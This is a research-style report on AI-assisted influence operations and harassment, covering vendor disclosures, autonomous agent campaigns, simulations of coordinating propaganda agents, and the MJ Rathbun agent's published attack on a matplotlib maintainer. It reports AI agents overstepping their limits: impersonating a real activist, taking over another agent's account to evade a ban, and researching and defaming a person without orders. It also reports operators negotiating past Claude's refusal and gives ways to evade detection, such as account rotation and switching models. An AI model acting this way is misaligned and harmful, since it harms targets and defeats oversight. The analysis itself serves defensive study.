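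The actor ran Claude on a private platform under a persona called "Deadshot". A master file set out the campaign's aims, and the software supplied it to Claude in hundreds of sessions. Managers at the Internet Research Agency had to give their staff topics and opinions every morning, but in this campaign the master file replaced much of that work.

Anthropic saw one Claude account, but that does not show that one person ran the network alone. The actor funded the network, and some of the money may have paid people to run the accounts. Anthropic describes in detail the briefs, reports and target lists that Claude wrote, but does not describe Claude logging in to the 300 accounts or posting from them. On 4 June 2026, accounts on X posted near-identical graphics under the hashtag #SudanIslamists, which suggests that whoever ran them put little effort into making them look independent.

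People had to deliver the testimony in Geneva. Anthropic's list of trends includes ghost-written testimony delivered in a live session of the Council. In its description of this case, however, Anthropic says only that the actor intended the two people to deliver the speeches, and that it cannot confirm whether any testimony or dossier reached its audience. The files on rapporteurs and journalists could have served a harassment campaign, but nobody has reported an attack that used them.

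### A Turkish platform aimed at Malaysia

BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, sold access to a platform that controlled about 1,000 fake accounts on X. Anthropic calls this case GTG-84005. The company used Claude Code to build dashboards for managing the accounts. It also loaded census data and millions of voter records to target all 222 Malaysian parliamentary constituencies by race, religion and attitudes to royalty. The platform supplied a false news site, "Malaysia Pulse", with rewritten articles from real Malaysian newspapers and from Russian and Chinese state media.

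Most of the skilled work was software engineering, which a company does once and then maintains. The program gave each new account a "warm-up" period of ordinary-looking activity before using it. Customers could set how many artificial views a target should receive, and one request was for a million views on the Malaysian prime minister's account. If all of those came from the platform's own accounts, each account would have had to supply about 1,000. Software can do that without writing any text, so the request is weak evidence of how many persuasive personas the company could run. The dashboards recorded views and likes in the millions, but those figures come from the company's own tools.

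The platform's operators also used it to generate dossiers with false allegations against an opposition politician and civil society organisations. Claude identified one dossier as material for political defamation and refused parts of the work. The operators then negotiated milder wording and continued.

The company tried to win a contract from Malaysia's national communications regulator, but Anthropic found no evidence that it succeeded. The request to boost the prime minister does not prove that he or his government commissioned it. Anthropic does not say how many people BBS employed on the platform, so nobody can calculate the number of accounts per person. Anthropic also found no sign that the content had spread into real communities.

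### An agent that posed as a real activist

An opposition movement with similar tools but no government behind it is a useful comparison. In GTG-84006, Anthropic investigated an operation aligned with the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group, and its political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran. At least four of the people involved worked for the Council's official media.

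They shared an agent platform called "Viktor", built on Claude, which kept long-term memory files of approved sources, banned words, rules for managing accounts and ways to avoid detection. The agent could keep producing content without a person directing each session. Anthropic found the same playbook in every workspace, although the users showed no visible signs of coordinating. The shared files had replaced some staff training and supervision.

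In the most striking task, an operator had the agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and impersonate him. The agent then held live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not realise an AI was involved. The impersonating accounts also sent a fabricated breaking news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. Separately, the group analysed about 51,944 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. At ten seconds a message, one person would need about three and a half working weeks just to read the messages.

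Content correctors still passed material to managers, and a committee approved it. The committee probably dealt with articles and videos, since it could hardly have approved every reply in a live conversation. The movement was willing to let an agent talk to its contacts but kept people in charge of publishing, presumably because a published mistake would embarrass the movement. A government unit that answers to headquarters has a similar reason to keep reviewers. If a person must approve each item, the number of reviewers limits output, however many accounts the software can handle.

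The group also scraped more than 500 channels and sorted people in Iran by city, age, occupation, political views and arrest history. That list would be dangerous if the Iranian police obtained it. An impersonator's conversations carry a similar risk, since people tell a trusted friend things they would not post in public.

### Agents that opened and ran accounts

The three operations above used models from a company that could monitor their activity. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, New York Times, September 2026) describes campaigns that avoided such monitoring. Groups linked to Iran, China and Israel downloaded Chinese open-weight models and used them to create agents. Hundreds of these agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with posts and coordinated their messages. American officials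 said this was one of the first times that agents using Chinese models had handled every stage of an influence campaign. In most cases, the operators had switched off the models' safeguards.

The Iranian campaign, which the officials and researchers called state-backed, targeted Americans in the first half of 2026. Its accounts posed as ordinary residents of large cities, shared memes and criticised Republicans. According to *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), which reprints much of the article, they had nearly 80,000 followers. That is far more than most covert networks attract, but the figure does not show how many followers were fake or followed several of the accounts. The agents also tagged journalists and politicians in comments, which matters for harassment because a tag can bring a comment to a journalist's notice even if the account has no followers.

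Much less is known about the Chinese campaign. *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026) describes it as an experiment with the same basic approach.

IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware firm NSO Group, ran the best-documented campaign. Its agents, built on a DeepSeek model, commented on the coming Israeli elections and posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT*, co-founder Maor Sellek told the Times that IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts and given the agents control of them, but only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. He said the comments, which were meant to boost engagement, had not been very successful.

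Sellek called the work defensive research and acknowledged that the company should have told the platforms. Posting on both sides is consistent with an experiment, but a company testing a product for sale might do the same. Meta said it had removed most of the linked accounts and described a coordinated effort to create fake accounts on several platforms. Whatever the purpose, the case shows that agents can take control of about a thousand accounts. The claim that agents did everything needs qualifying, because IntelEye bought its accounts from someone else.

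The evidence on the other campaigns is thinner. The American officials spoke anonymously, and neither they nor the researchers said how many people were involved. In August Meta had reported a "technically significant development" in the use of AI and identified Iranian and Israeli campaigns, but gave no details. "Minimal human interaction" could mean one person checking a screen each morning or a team repairing the system all day. People certainly chose the audience and the political line, set up the models and disabled the safeguards. The officials and researchers also described the campaigns as crude.

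### The GoLaxy documents

A year earlier, researchers at Vanderbilt University had obtained leaked internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company closely aligned with the government's interests. According to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, the company appeared to collect information from social media profiles, then use generative AI to create personas that could adapt their messages to different audiences. Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues (2025) discuss the product, called the "Smart Propaganda System", in *Scaling Laws*, a podcast with two of the Vanderbilt researchers. The system reportedly collected millions of data points a day.

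If the documents are genuine, they are good evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to build and offer. They are weaker evidence of how well the system worked, because a company has reason to flatter its own product. The researchers describe content that "feels authentic, adapts in real-time and avoids detection", but only tests on real platforms could show whether platforms or users failed to detect it.

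The documents also contain evidence that GoLaxy used personas, but it is uncertain whether AI ran them. The company allegedly deployed personas before Taiwan's election in January 2024, and against opposition to the national security law that Beijing imposed on Hong Kong in 2020. Axios names DeepSeek's open-source reasoning model among GoLaxy's tools, but DeepSeek released that model in January 2025, too late for either operation. Either the company used older software for those operations, or people did more of the work than the later product would require.

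The third claim concerns files on at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders. Someone can compile a profile of a person without targeting them, and much of the information about a member of Congress is public.

GoLaxy denied the claims, and Axios could not verify the documents. The researchers had not released them, so outsiders could not match a persona in the files to a real account, as OpenAI's investigators did with the Japanese hashtag. The documents do not establish how many accounts GoLaxy ran or how many employees it needed.

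### Planted articles and batches of comments

OpenAI's October 2026 findings show more modest uses of AI. The company banned accounts linked to two operations, one in Iran and one in Russia, that it describes in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*.

The Iranian operators had ChatGPT write batches of political comments in English and Persian. The comments attracted few likes, views or replies, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The operation resembled an older Iran-linked network that OpenAI first disrupted in August 2024. OpenAI reported in *STORM-2035* (2025) that the older network had returned and was generating short comments in English and Spanish for accounts that posed as local residents.

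The Iranian operators did better with fewer identities. Using seven fake journalists, they placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen online publications between July 2025 and October 2026, a rate of six or seven a month. One of the publications had almost two million Facebook followers. The operators used ChatGPT to improve long English articles and write pitches to editors. One fluent writer could have produced that many articles without AI, so AI probably helped mainly by improving the English. Darren Linvill, who reconstructed part of the Chinese activity on X, told NPR that AI helped the operators write English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

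Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) adds that the activity looked like the work of a for-hire company that OpenAI could not identify. Commercial suppliers appear in most recent cases, including the Turkish and Israeli ones. C. Shawn Eib of the disinformation detection firm Alethea told Axios that generative AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to offer such services. A government that buys from these firms may never learn how many people ran its accounts.

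The Russian operation used AI mainly for paperwork. Its operators wrote internal reports with ChatGPT, as the Chinese police-linked user did, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material. They controlled a supposed research body, the Social Research Center, through an invented person called Mia Clark. The centre employed real people in Latin America, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

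The operators also claimed to have sent an email in May 2026 that appeared to come from an education authority in Lima. It told schools to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. The Peruvian and Polish press covered the email, and some stories included a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. OpenAI warned that the operators also took credit for events they had not caused, but it still rated the operation Category Five, higher than any other it had disrupted.

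### Reach compared with the number of accounts

The operations with the most accounts did not rank highest on the Breakout Scale. The table includes another commercial network, run by the French advertising agency LKM Company. Anthropic found that the agency had used Claude to supply about 70 false news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, most of which drew little visible response.

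| Operation | Fake accounts or identities | People known to be involved | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE-linked actor | About 300 accounts | One | Three |
| Turkish platform, Malaysia | About 1,000 accounts | Not given | Two |
| MEK-aligned group | Not given | At least four | Two |
| LKM Company | About 320 accounts | Not given | Two |
| Iranian operators, comments | Not given | Not given | Two |
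| Iranian operators, articles | Seven journalists | Not given | Four |
| Russian research centre | One main persona | Unwitting local staff, number not given | Five |
| Iranian agents | Not given | Not given | None reported |
| IntelEye | About 1,000 working accounts | Not given | None reported |
| GoLaxy | Not given | Not given | None reported |

Existing media explain much of the difference in reach. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, and found that those that place material in real media tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. Anthropic likewise found that operations reached the most real people when state media distributed their content. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking actor used Claude to prepare material for a radio station that broadcast it daily. Anthropic rated that operation Category Four. The station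 still employed staff, and the actor also used Claude to help manage them by writing employment contracts, scoring them and recommending whom to dismiss.

The ratings don't measure some of the effect of harassment. The activist's contacts had reason to trust the impersonator who sent them a false headline, but reaching them barely raises the rating.

### What limits the number of accounts per person

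A person who divided an eight-hour day equally among 300 accounts could spend 96 seconds on each. With 1,000 accounts, that drops to 29 seconds. Nobody can read and answer conversations at that pace, so one person can run such a network only if software does nearly all the work and leaves the operator a few problems to handle.

The number of accounts one operator can run then depends on how often something goes wrong. No published case gives the real rate, so the percentages here are invented. Suppose that on a given day 2 per cent of 1,000 accounts need a person's help, perhaps because a platform demands an identity check, and each takes ten minutes. The operator spends 200 minutes on them. At 5 per cent the problems take 500 minutes, more than a full working day. A platform that challenges more accounts can therefore raise a unit's wage bill even if it never identifies the whole network.

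An operation also has costs that software cannot remove. Four of these matter most:

- **Phone verification.** Many services send a code to a mobile number before they open an account, so the operator needs a supply of numbers. AI companies impose this cost too. Iranian propaganda officials used foreign phone numbers and virtual private networks to register for Claude, which blocks access from Iran.
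- **Network addresses.** Platforms can link accounts that connect from the same place, so the Turkish platform regularly renewed the addresses its accounts used.
- **Ageing.** A new account with no history looks suspicious, and the Turkish company's warm-up period delayed its use. Software can do the warming up, but the time still has to pass.
- **Replacement.** Platforms remove accounts, and the operation has to obtain new ones.

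IntelEye's experience shows how much faulty accounts can add to these costs. If only one purchased account in ten works, each usable account costs ten times the advertised price. At that rate, if platforms removed half of a network's 1,000 working accounts each month, the company would have to buy 5,000 a month to replace them. Agents might do the buying, but the company would still have to pay for the accounts. In a country with low wages, the accounts could cost more than the staff whom the agents replaced.

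Ageing accounts is a particular difficulty for harassment because attacks may need to start quickly. Attacks on the Hong Kong activist in the Citizen Lab study began the day after she appeared in the media. To respond that quickly with credible accounts, a unit must prepare them in advance and pay to maintain them even in quiet months. It can avoid some of this cost by using fresh accounts. In Sneer Review, an operation OpenAI exposed, a "main" account would post a comment and several others would reply. The main account had often apparently been created for that one post. Such an account needs no followers or history to abuse someone, and the unit loses little when the platform removes it. It would be much less useful for befriending an exile or passing as a member of her community.

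Open-weight models also remove the work of switching accounts. A Bangladeshi operator who generated false news with Claude rotated through 29 accounts to get around usage limits and detection. A unit that runs a model on its own machines does not need to do this, because the developer cannot ban it. It must pay for the computers and a technician to maintain them, though one technician could serve many operators.

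## Agents acting without direction: two simulations and one real attack

Nobody has published the instructions that operators gave the Iranian, Chinese and Israeli agents, so outsiders cannot tell how much those agents did without direction. Two research teams built artificial social networks where they could record every instruction and action as agents tried to sway simulated users. In February 2026, an agent on the open internet came closer to harassment when it researched a real person and published an attack on him, apparently without orders.

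### Ten agents that promoted a candidate

Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), a team led from the University of Southern California and the University of Naples, tested whether agents would coordinate a campaign if nobody scripted their moves. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, they put 50 agents on a simulated platform resembling X, all running on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from late 2024. Ten acted as operators, instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other forty played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Half of the forty shared the campaign's politics and half opposed them.

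The researchers compared three conditions and ran each one three times, for 50 rounds. In the first, the operators knew only their goal. In the second, they also had a list of the other operators' names. In the third, they had the list and held a private discussion every five rounds. Before each discussion, they received figures on how their recent posts had performed. Each operator then made three recommendations, and a separate agent ranked the best five, which became the plan for the next rounds.

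| Measure | Goal only | Names known | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operators' re-shares that went to other operators' posts | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Share of operators' comments that went to other operators | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Density of links among operators | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Similarity of operators' posts (1 = identical) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in the posts that operators re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
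| Share of all original posts with the hashtag | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Re-shares by ordinary users per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

Density is the share of possible links that the operators used. Ten operators have 90 possible one-way links, so they used about 67 when they knew only the goal and about 80 in the other two conditions. Ordinary users scored much lower than the operators on both measures of likeness, at about 0.62 for post similarity and 0.11 for overlap in what they re-shared.

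The main finding is that giving operators a list of their teammates' names produced nearly as much coordination as regular discussion. Judging by the logs, an operator that recognised a teammate's post could re-share it, and other operators then saw that the post was doing well and copied or re-shared it too. One agent explained that it was re-sharing a post because several teammates had already engaged with it.

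"Nearly as much" is accurate for who interacted with whom, but less so for the content of the campaign. For the hashtag and the overlap in re-shared posts, the names alone brought only about two fifths of the gain from discussion. The network measures may also have been close to their maximum, since operators that already use 80 of 90 links can add few more. The university reported that a later version with 500 agents gave consistent results (Ballon, 2026, *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*).

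A more serious doubt is whether the agents coordinated on their own. Orlando and colleagues state that they gave the agents no explicit guidelines for coordinating in any condition, but their appendix describes the second set of instructions as the first plus "explicit instructions for coordination". If the appendix is right, the agents may have coordinated because the researchers told them to. The agents also needed little help to find each other. Even when they knew only the goal, 82 per cent of their re-shares went to fellow operators, perhaps because at first nobody else used the hashtag.

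A state would save labour on management. Writing a list of account names takes much less work than writing the daily instructions that the Saudi commenters received, and the agents needed no further orders once they had the list. The same behaviour would suit a staged conversation like the one in which four fake accounts insulted Guo Wengui. In the simulation, however, the agents praised a candidate and one another, and nobody tested whether they would keep up an attack on someone.

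### A manager and a thousand operators

Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, simulated a whole influence campaign on a much larger scale. Three of the researchers, Schroeder, Cha and Kunst, had earlier argued that swarms of agents could overcome the limits of human-run operations. Their simulation had three kinds of agent:

- **Civilians**, 10,000 in the main experiments, posted, followed one another and held opinions that the researchers measured.
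- **Operators**, 1,000 of them, had public accounts. Each saw a limited part of the platform and chose one permitted action at a time. If the action needed text, the model wrote it in a separate step.
- **The manager** had no public account. It received summaries of the campaign's progress and sent the operators private guidance.

The campaign went through ten phases, starting with reconnaissance and designing a narrative. The operators then established themselves on the platform, published material, relayed it through other accounts and amplified it. Near the end, the manager reviewed the results and could send the campaign back to an earlier phase. Software therefore did the recording and reporting that staff had done at the Internet Research Agency.

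### How IO Factory measures a change of opinion

A post had no effect in the simulation unless a civilian came across it. The system then recorded an exposure, and a language model acting as judge rated how relevant and persuasive the post was, which way it pointed and how confident the judge was in that reading. The system used a formula to work out how far the civilian's opinion moved on a scale from 0 to 10:

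Δ = *p* × *τ* × *u* × *r* × *λ* × *d* × *γ*

Here *p* is the post's persuasiveness, *τ* the civilian's trust in its source, *u* a weight for that civilian, *r* a discount for seeing the same post again, *λ* a rate the researchers set for each topic, *d* the direction and *γ* the judge's confidence. If any factor is zero, the opinion does not change.

The researchers also ran each experiment without the manager and operators, keeping the same civilians and rules. They called the difference "directional lift":

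lift = *q* × [(change in average opinion with the campaign) − (change without it)]

The sign *q* is 1 if the campaign is meant to raise the average and −1 if it is meant to lower it. Suppose trust in an institution falls by 0.4 points with the campaign and by 0.1 without it. The lift is then 0.3, because trust would have fallen by 0.1 anyway.

One campaign tried to increase both support for eating insects and trust in Russia, and raised them by 0.132 and 0.130 respectively. Another tried to reduce trust in public institutions and reduced it by 0.336. Each figure is a statistically significant average over 13 matched pairs of runs. The changes amount to between 1 and 3.4 per cent of the scale.

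The differences were statistically significant, meaning they were unlikely to come from random variation between runs, but this does not make their size realistic. Doubling the rate *λ* would have moved opinions roughly twice as far. The conditions also favoured the campaign, because one account in eleven was an operator and about half the civilians had some recorded interaction with one, whereas exposure to the Internet Research Agency's tweets was far more concentrated. Olejnik and colleagues say that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion. They also did not compare the agents with paid staff or simple bots, so the lifts cannot show that agents do better than either.

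The main experiments used Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google. Olejnik writes in *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation* that the system also worked with Qwen3.6, GLM-5.2 and other open-weight models. The paper more cautiously describes those runs as preliminary and notes that some models may produce more specific narratives than others. The team also ran a test with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators, mainly to show that the system could handle that many.

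"Fully autonomous" fairly describes the runs themselves, during which nobody approved individual actions. Beforehand, people chose which opinions to change and in which direction, and defined the agents' possible actions and the rules for moving between phases. Olejnik mentions months of designing, running and analysing campaigns. A government would need to do similar engineering work, though it could then reuse the system for other campaigns.

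### What neither simulation tests

Neither experiment involved real people. Language models wrote the ordinary users' posts, and real users may be more suspicious, more bored or less likely to see the campaign.

The platform also put few obstacles in the operators' way. They received working accounts at the start, whereas most of the accounts that IntelEye bought did not work. Platforms removed accounts in the operation against Sanae Takaichi, but nobody removed the operators' accounts once their campaign began. Olejnik and colleagues propose adding moderation to future experiments, which would show how well their agents recover from such losses.

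Most importantly for harassment, neither simulation had a victim. A real target can block accounts, publish a reply, complain to the platform or call the police. She can also stop writing, which is what the harassers want, but neither experiment could measure that. The best evidence of how a person responds to an attack by an agent comes from an accident.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free charting program downloaded about 130 million times a month. Maintainers review the changes that other programmers propose. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of his four blog posts about the case, Shambaugh explains that matplotlib had begun requiring that a human understand each change, because AI tools were producing too many poor ones.

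In February 2026 an account named MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib on GitHub, the website where the project's maintainers manage its code. The account belonged to an AI agent running on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model work on its owner's computer for days with little supervision. Willison (2026), a software developer who was not part of the dispute, thought the code was clearly AI-generated and noticed that the account's profile had crab, shrimp and lobster emoji of the kind OpenClaw users favour. Shambaugh, who had set the task aside for new human contributors, closed the request on 11 February. According to *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026), matplotlib was the only project in its comparison that explicitly barred agents and set out consequences.

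The agent published a log of its next steps, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026). It searched Shambaugh's record on GitHub and found that the project had accepted similar improvements from him. One had made the software 25 per cent faster, while the agent had measured a gain of 36 per cent from its own change. The agent put a post of about 1,100 words on its website, using this comparison to accuse him of hypocrisy, and linked to it in the discussion of the rejected code. The link had the wrong address, so it deleted the comment and posted a new one. It planned to monitor Shambaugh's response and perhaps appeal to the other maintainers. According to the log, the agent went from submitting its code to attacking Shambaugh in public in about two hours.

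The post described Shambaugh as insecure, prejudiced and afraid that AI would make him worthless. He says it presented invented details as facts and used personal information from elsewhere on the internet. The comparison of speeds was also misleading, since the maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile and machine-dependent to be worth making.

### What the owner did

The agent's owner came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. According to Shambaugh's account of the owner's statement, the owner called the agent a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software. The owner had set up a separate virtual machine and accounts, and told the agent to find and fix bugs, schedule its own work and write a blog. Most of the owner's later messages were five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the owner usually replied with something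 like "you respond, dont ask me".

The table uses the stages of a harassment campaign and assumes that the owner's account is true.

| Stage | The agent | The owner |
|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | Searched his GitHub record and the web | Nothing |
| Preparing accounts and material | Built the website and wrote the post | Provided the machine and accounts, and asked for a blog |
| Public attack | Published the post, linked to it and corrected the link | Nothing |
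| Mass reporting, private threats, pressure on family or employer | None | None |
| Reporting to superiors | Told the owner about the negative reaction | Replied "you should act more professional" |

By this account, the attack itself took no human labour. The owner had set up the agent for another purpose, and it used the same website and GitHub account for the attack.

MJ Rathbun's instructions were not obviously malicious either. OpenClaw agents take their personality from a text file that both owner and agent can edit. MJ Rathbun's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included the line "Don't stand down", but also an instruction not to be an "asshole". The owner did not know when some of the combative lines were added.

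### Whether anyone ordered the attack

Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without its owner's instruction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that the owner directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a person was pretending to be an agent.

Shambaugh's strongest evidence that software ran the account is its pattern of activity. He and Robert Lehmann, a reader who had worked out how to extract the data, found that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The attack appeared eight hours into that stretch. The regular activity makes a human impostor unlikely but, as Shambaugh acknowledges, does not show who had the idea of attacking him. The owner could have sent the agent a message at any time, and no outsider has seen the agent's private logs.

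The owner's denial is weak evidence, since they were anonymous and had good reason to minimise their part. One line reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the owner probably left out a "not", since the surrounding sentences deny any involvement. In the AI Incident Database, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) appears under a heading in which the agent "allegedly" published the post.

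An agent that attacks on request would be more useful to a government than one that attacks spontaneously. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a test in which a researcher posed as an agent's owner, made up an emergency involving a named man and told the agent to spread the accusation as widely as possible. After this one false instruction, the agent emailed its full mailing list and tried to post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but its account there was temporarily suspended. The test also suggests a danger for the operators, since a target or one of the target's allies might redirect the agent by passing as its owner.

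### How the attack affected Shambaugh

The attack did not get the code accepted or drive Shambaugh away, and within hours he had started writing a public reply. In his second post, he estimates that about a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with the agent, usually where people had linked directly to its post instead of his account or the full discussion. That is a rough impression, and his own reply probably drew much of the attention, but some readers did find the agent's version convincing when they saw it first.

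Shambaugh was also an unusually well-prepared target. He had removed his personal information from data brokers, knew how OpenClaw agents worked and recognised that the author was software, so he did not have to worry that an obsessive person might come to his house. An Iranian or Uyghur exile who receives similar abuse from an account with a human name has good reason to worry about who is behind it.

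The agent later apologised in the discussion and on its blog, and Shambaugh reports no further attacks from it. The attack consisted of a single post and a link, so it provides little evidence about whether an agent could keep up a harassment campaign for months.

### What a state would have to add

The case is good evidence that an agent can research, write and publish an attack on a named person without a prompt for each step. The agent used ordinary tools and models that were available in February 2026. A state using such agents for harassment would still need to control them, disguise them and give them non-public information.

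Control is the least obvious of these needs. MJ Rathbun published its methods, remarking that "Research is weaponizable", and then apologised to its target. Either would embarrass a secret police unit. The unit could review every post, which would use up some of the labour saved, or build software to restrict what its agents publish, which takes engineers. An agent with fewer restrictions needs less supervision but is more likely to attack the wrong person or reveal who runs it.

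A covert campaign would also need accounts that pass as human, whereas MJ Rathbun was openly an AI and used one GitHub account and its own website. Its owner reduced one risk of exposure by switching between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything the agent did. A state could reduce the same risk by running open-weight models on its own machines.

Agents may also become better at evading platform bans. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a collection of incidents from public sources, includes the attack on Shambaugh and a case in which an agent that had lost access to Discord, a chat service, took over another agent's account to keep posting. The incidents come largely from user reports, and they are isolated acts that don't show agents can reliably keep hundreds of accounts active.

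Shambaugh's record on GitHub was public and easy to search. The most frightening material in a campaign against an exile, such as a brother's workplace or a mother's address, may exist only in police files. An agent could use those files only if officials gave it access.

Few other cases of harassment by agents are on record. In November 2026, the researcher Matias (2026) shared a link to Shambaugh's story, predicted that both accidental and deliberate harassment by agents would become more common, and asked whether anyone was collecting examples.

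## How much labour agents could save

The attack on Scott Shambaugh took no human labour once the agent was running, but it consisted of one post and a link. A state-run campaign lasts for months and includes work that software cannot do, so the saving has to be estimated for each task. The seven stages of a campaign involve five tasks: research on targets, writing and translation, posting and account upkeep, internal reporting, and offline work such as visits to relatives. Mass reporting and sending threats by message count as posting here, because operators do both from accounts.

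### Who did each task

| Operation | Research | Writing and translation | Posting and accounts | Internal reporting | Offline work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Research Agency | People | People | People, with scheduling tools | People | People |
| Chinese 912 police unit | People | People, with translation software | People | People | People |
| Chinese police-linked user's teams | People with AI | People with AI | People | People with AI | People |
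| Chinese religious affairs desk | Mostly AI | Mostly AI | None reported | Mostly AI | None reported |
| Iranian agents, 2026 | Not known | AI | AI | Not known | None reported |
| MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Shambaugh | AI | AI | AI | AI | None |

The state-run operations used AI for research, writing and paperwork before they used it to run accounts. Only the AI agent MJ Rathbun did every desk task, and it did so for a single attack.

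Some of the gaps exist because OpenAI and Anthropic see what users ask their models to do, but seldom see who logs in to a social media account afterwards. Operators may therefore have automated more of the posting than the table shows.

Nobody has published staff hours for any of these operations before and after it adopted AI. A calculation can still show which tasks matter most, but its inputs are guesses.

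### A worked example

The share of the original labour that remains after a unit adopts agents is:

remaining labour = Σ *s*(1 − *a* + *ar*)

Here *s* is one task's share of all staff hours, *a* is the fraction of that task that agents take over, and *r* is the time people spend checking each hour of work agents take over. For each task, people still do the remaining 1 − *a* themselves and spend *ar* on checking. The sum covers all five tasks.

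Every figure in the next table is an assumption, including a checking time of *r* = 0.1, or six minutes for each automated hour.

| Task | Share of staff hours (*s*) | Part automated (*a*) | Labour remaining, as a share of the original total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 20% | 80% | 5.6% |
| Writing and translation | 25% | 90% | 4.75% |
| Posting and account upkeep | 25% | 60% | 11.5% |
| Internal reporting | 15% | 80% | 4.2% |
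| Offline work | 15% | 0% | 15% |
| Total | 100% | | 41.05% |

About 41 per cent of the labour remains. The Chinese police-linked user claimed 300 operators for one province. About 123 people could do the same work, or all 300 could do about 2.4 times as much.

The cases partly support the order of the automation rates, but not their exact values. Writing has the highest rate because models have written in languages that operators did not know. Research and reporting are a little lower because somebody has to choose the subjects and supply facts that exist only in police files or in officers' memories. Posting is lower still because a person often has to deal with failed accounts.

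Posting and offline work make up about two thirds of the labour that remains. Agents could save little more on writing, the task for which language models are best known. If they did all of it instead of 90 per cent, the unit would need seven fewer people. Raising their share of posting from 60 to 90 per cent would save another twenty.

### Musser's 2023 model and the cost of checking

The checking time is the least certain input, and an older calculation gives some idea of its range. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimates what propagandists would save if a language model drafted short posts and a person approved each one. Its wages and quotas come from press reports about Russian commenters. In 2022, for example, Cyber Front Z, a group apparently linked to the Internet Research Agency, offered one reporter between $1.41 and $2.78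 an hour and expected 200 comments per shift. Across all the reports, a human-written post cost between $0.06 and $1.91 in wages, and $0.44 on average. A model's draft cost at most about $0.02.

Using a model is cheaper when:

(*w*/(*αL*) + *IC*) / *p* < *w*/*L*

The right side is the cost of a handwritten post, which is the hourly wage *w* divided by *L*, the number of posts a person writes in an hour. On the left, *α* is how many times faster a person can obtain and check a draft than write a post, *IC* is the cost of running the model for one draft, and *p* is the share of drafts good enough to use. Dividing by *p* accounts for the drafts the reviewer throws away.

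Suppose the average post costs $0.44 to write by hand, checking is five times as fast as writing, a draft costs one cent and three quarters of the drafts are usable. Each usable post then costs (0.088 + 0.01)/0.75, or about $0.13, a saving of 70 per cent. If only one draft in five is usable, the cost rises to $0.49 and writing by hand is cheaper. Musser sampled thousands of combinations of assumptions and found that, on average, a model became worthwhile when about a quarter of its drafts were usable.

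Musser used values of *α* between 2 and 10, so checking a draft took between a tenth and half as long as writing a post. The six minutes an hour in the worked example is at the favourable end of that range. Discarded drafts add to the checking time.

Musser also considered whether AI companies could make misuse expensive by banning accounts. Each ban took up between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time. If every output had a 10 per cent chance of being detected, the operator would go back to writing by hand, unless a downloadable model was available. The operator would then switch to that model, so even if it worked only 90 per cent as well, monitoring could add less than $250,000 to the cost of a campaign of ten million posts. The operators who targeted Sanae Takaichi managed without ChatGPT's help within two weeks of its refusal.

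Much of Musser's analysis is now out of date. It used GPT-4 prices, and Musser thought operators would seldom fully automate a campaign with 2023 models. Three years later, American officials told Frenkel and colleagues that agents had handled every stage of several campaigns. The cost model is still limited, however, because it covers only content, and Musser warned that maintaining accounts often costs more. In the worked example, a 70 per cent saving on writing alone would cut staff hours by 17.5 per cent, leaving about 248 of the 300 people.

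### Changing the assumptions

The next table varies the worked example. In the rows where the share of offline work changes, the other four shares shrink or grow in proportion.

| Assumption | Labour remaining | Staff needed, from 300 | Work that 300 staff could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 41% | 123 | 2.4 times |
| No offline work | 31% | 92 | 3.3 times |
| Offline work takes 40% of hours | 58% | 175 | 1.7 times |
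| Checking takes 30 minutes per automated hour | 67% | 202 | 1.5 times |
| Offline work takes 40%, and checking takes 30 minutes | 77% | 231 | 1.3 times |
| Agents do 90% of posting and account upkeep | 34% | 103 | 2.9 times |

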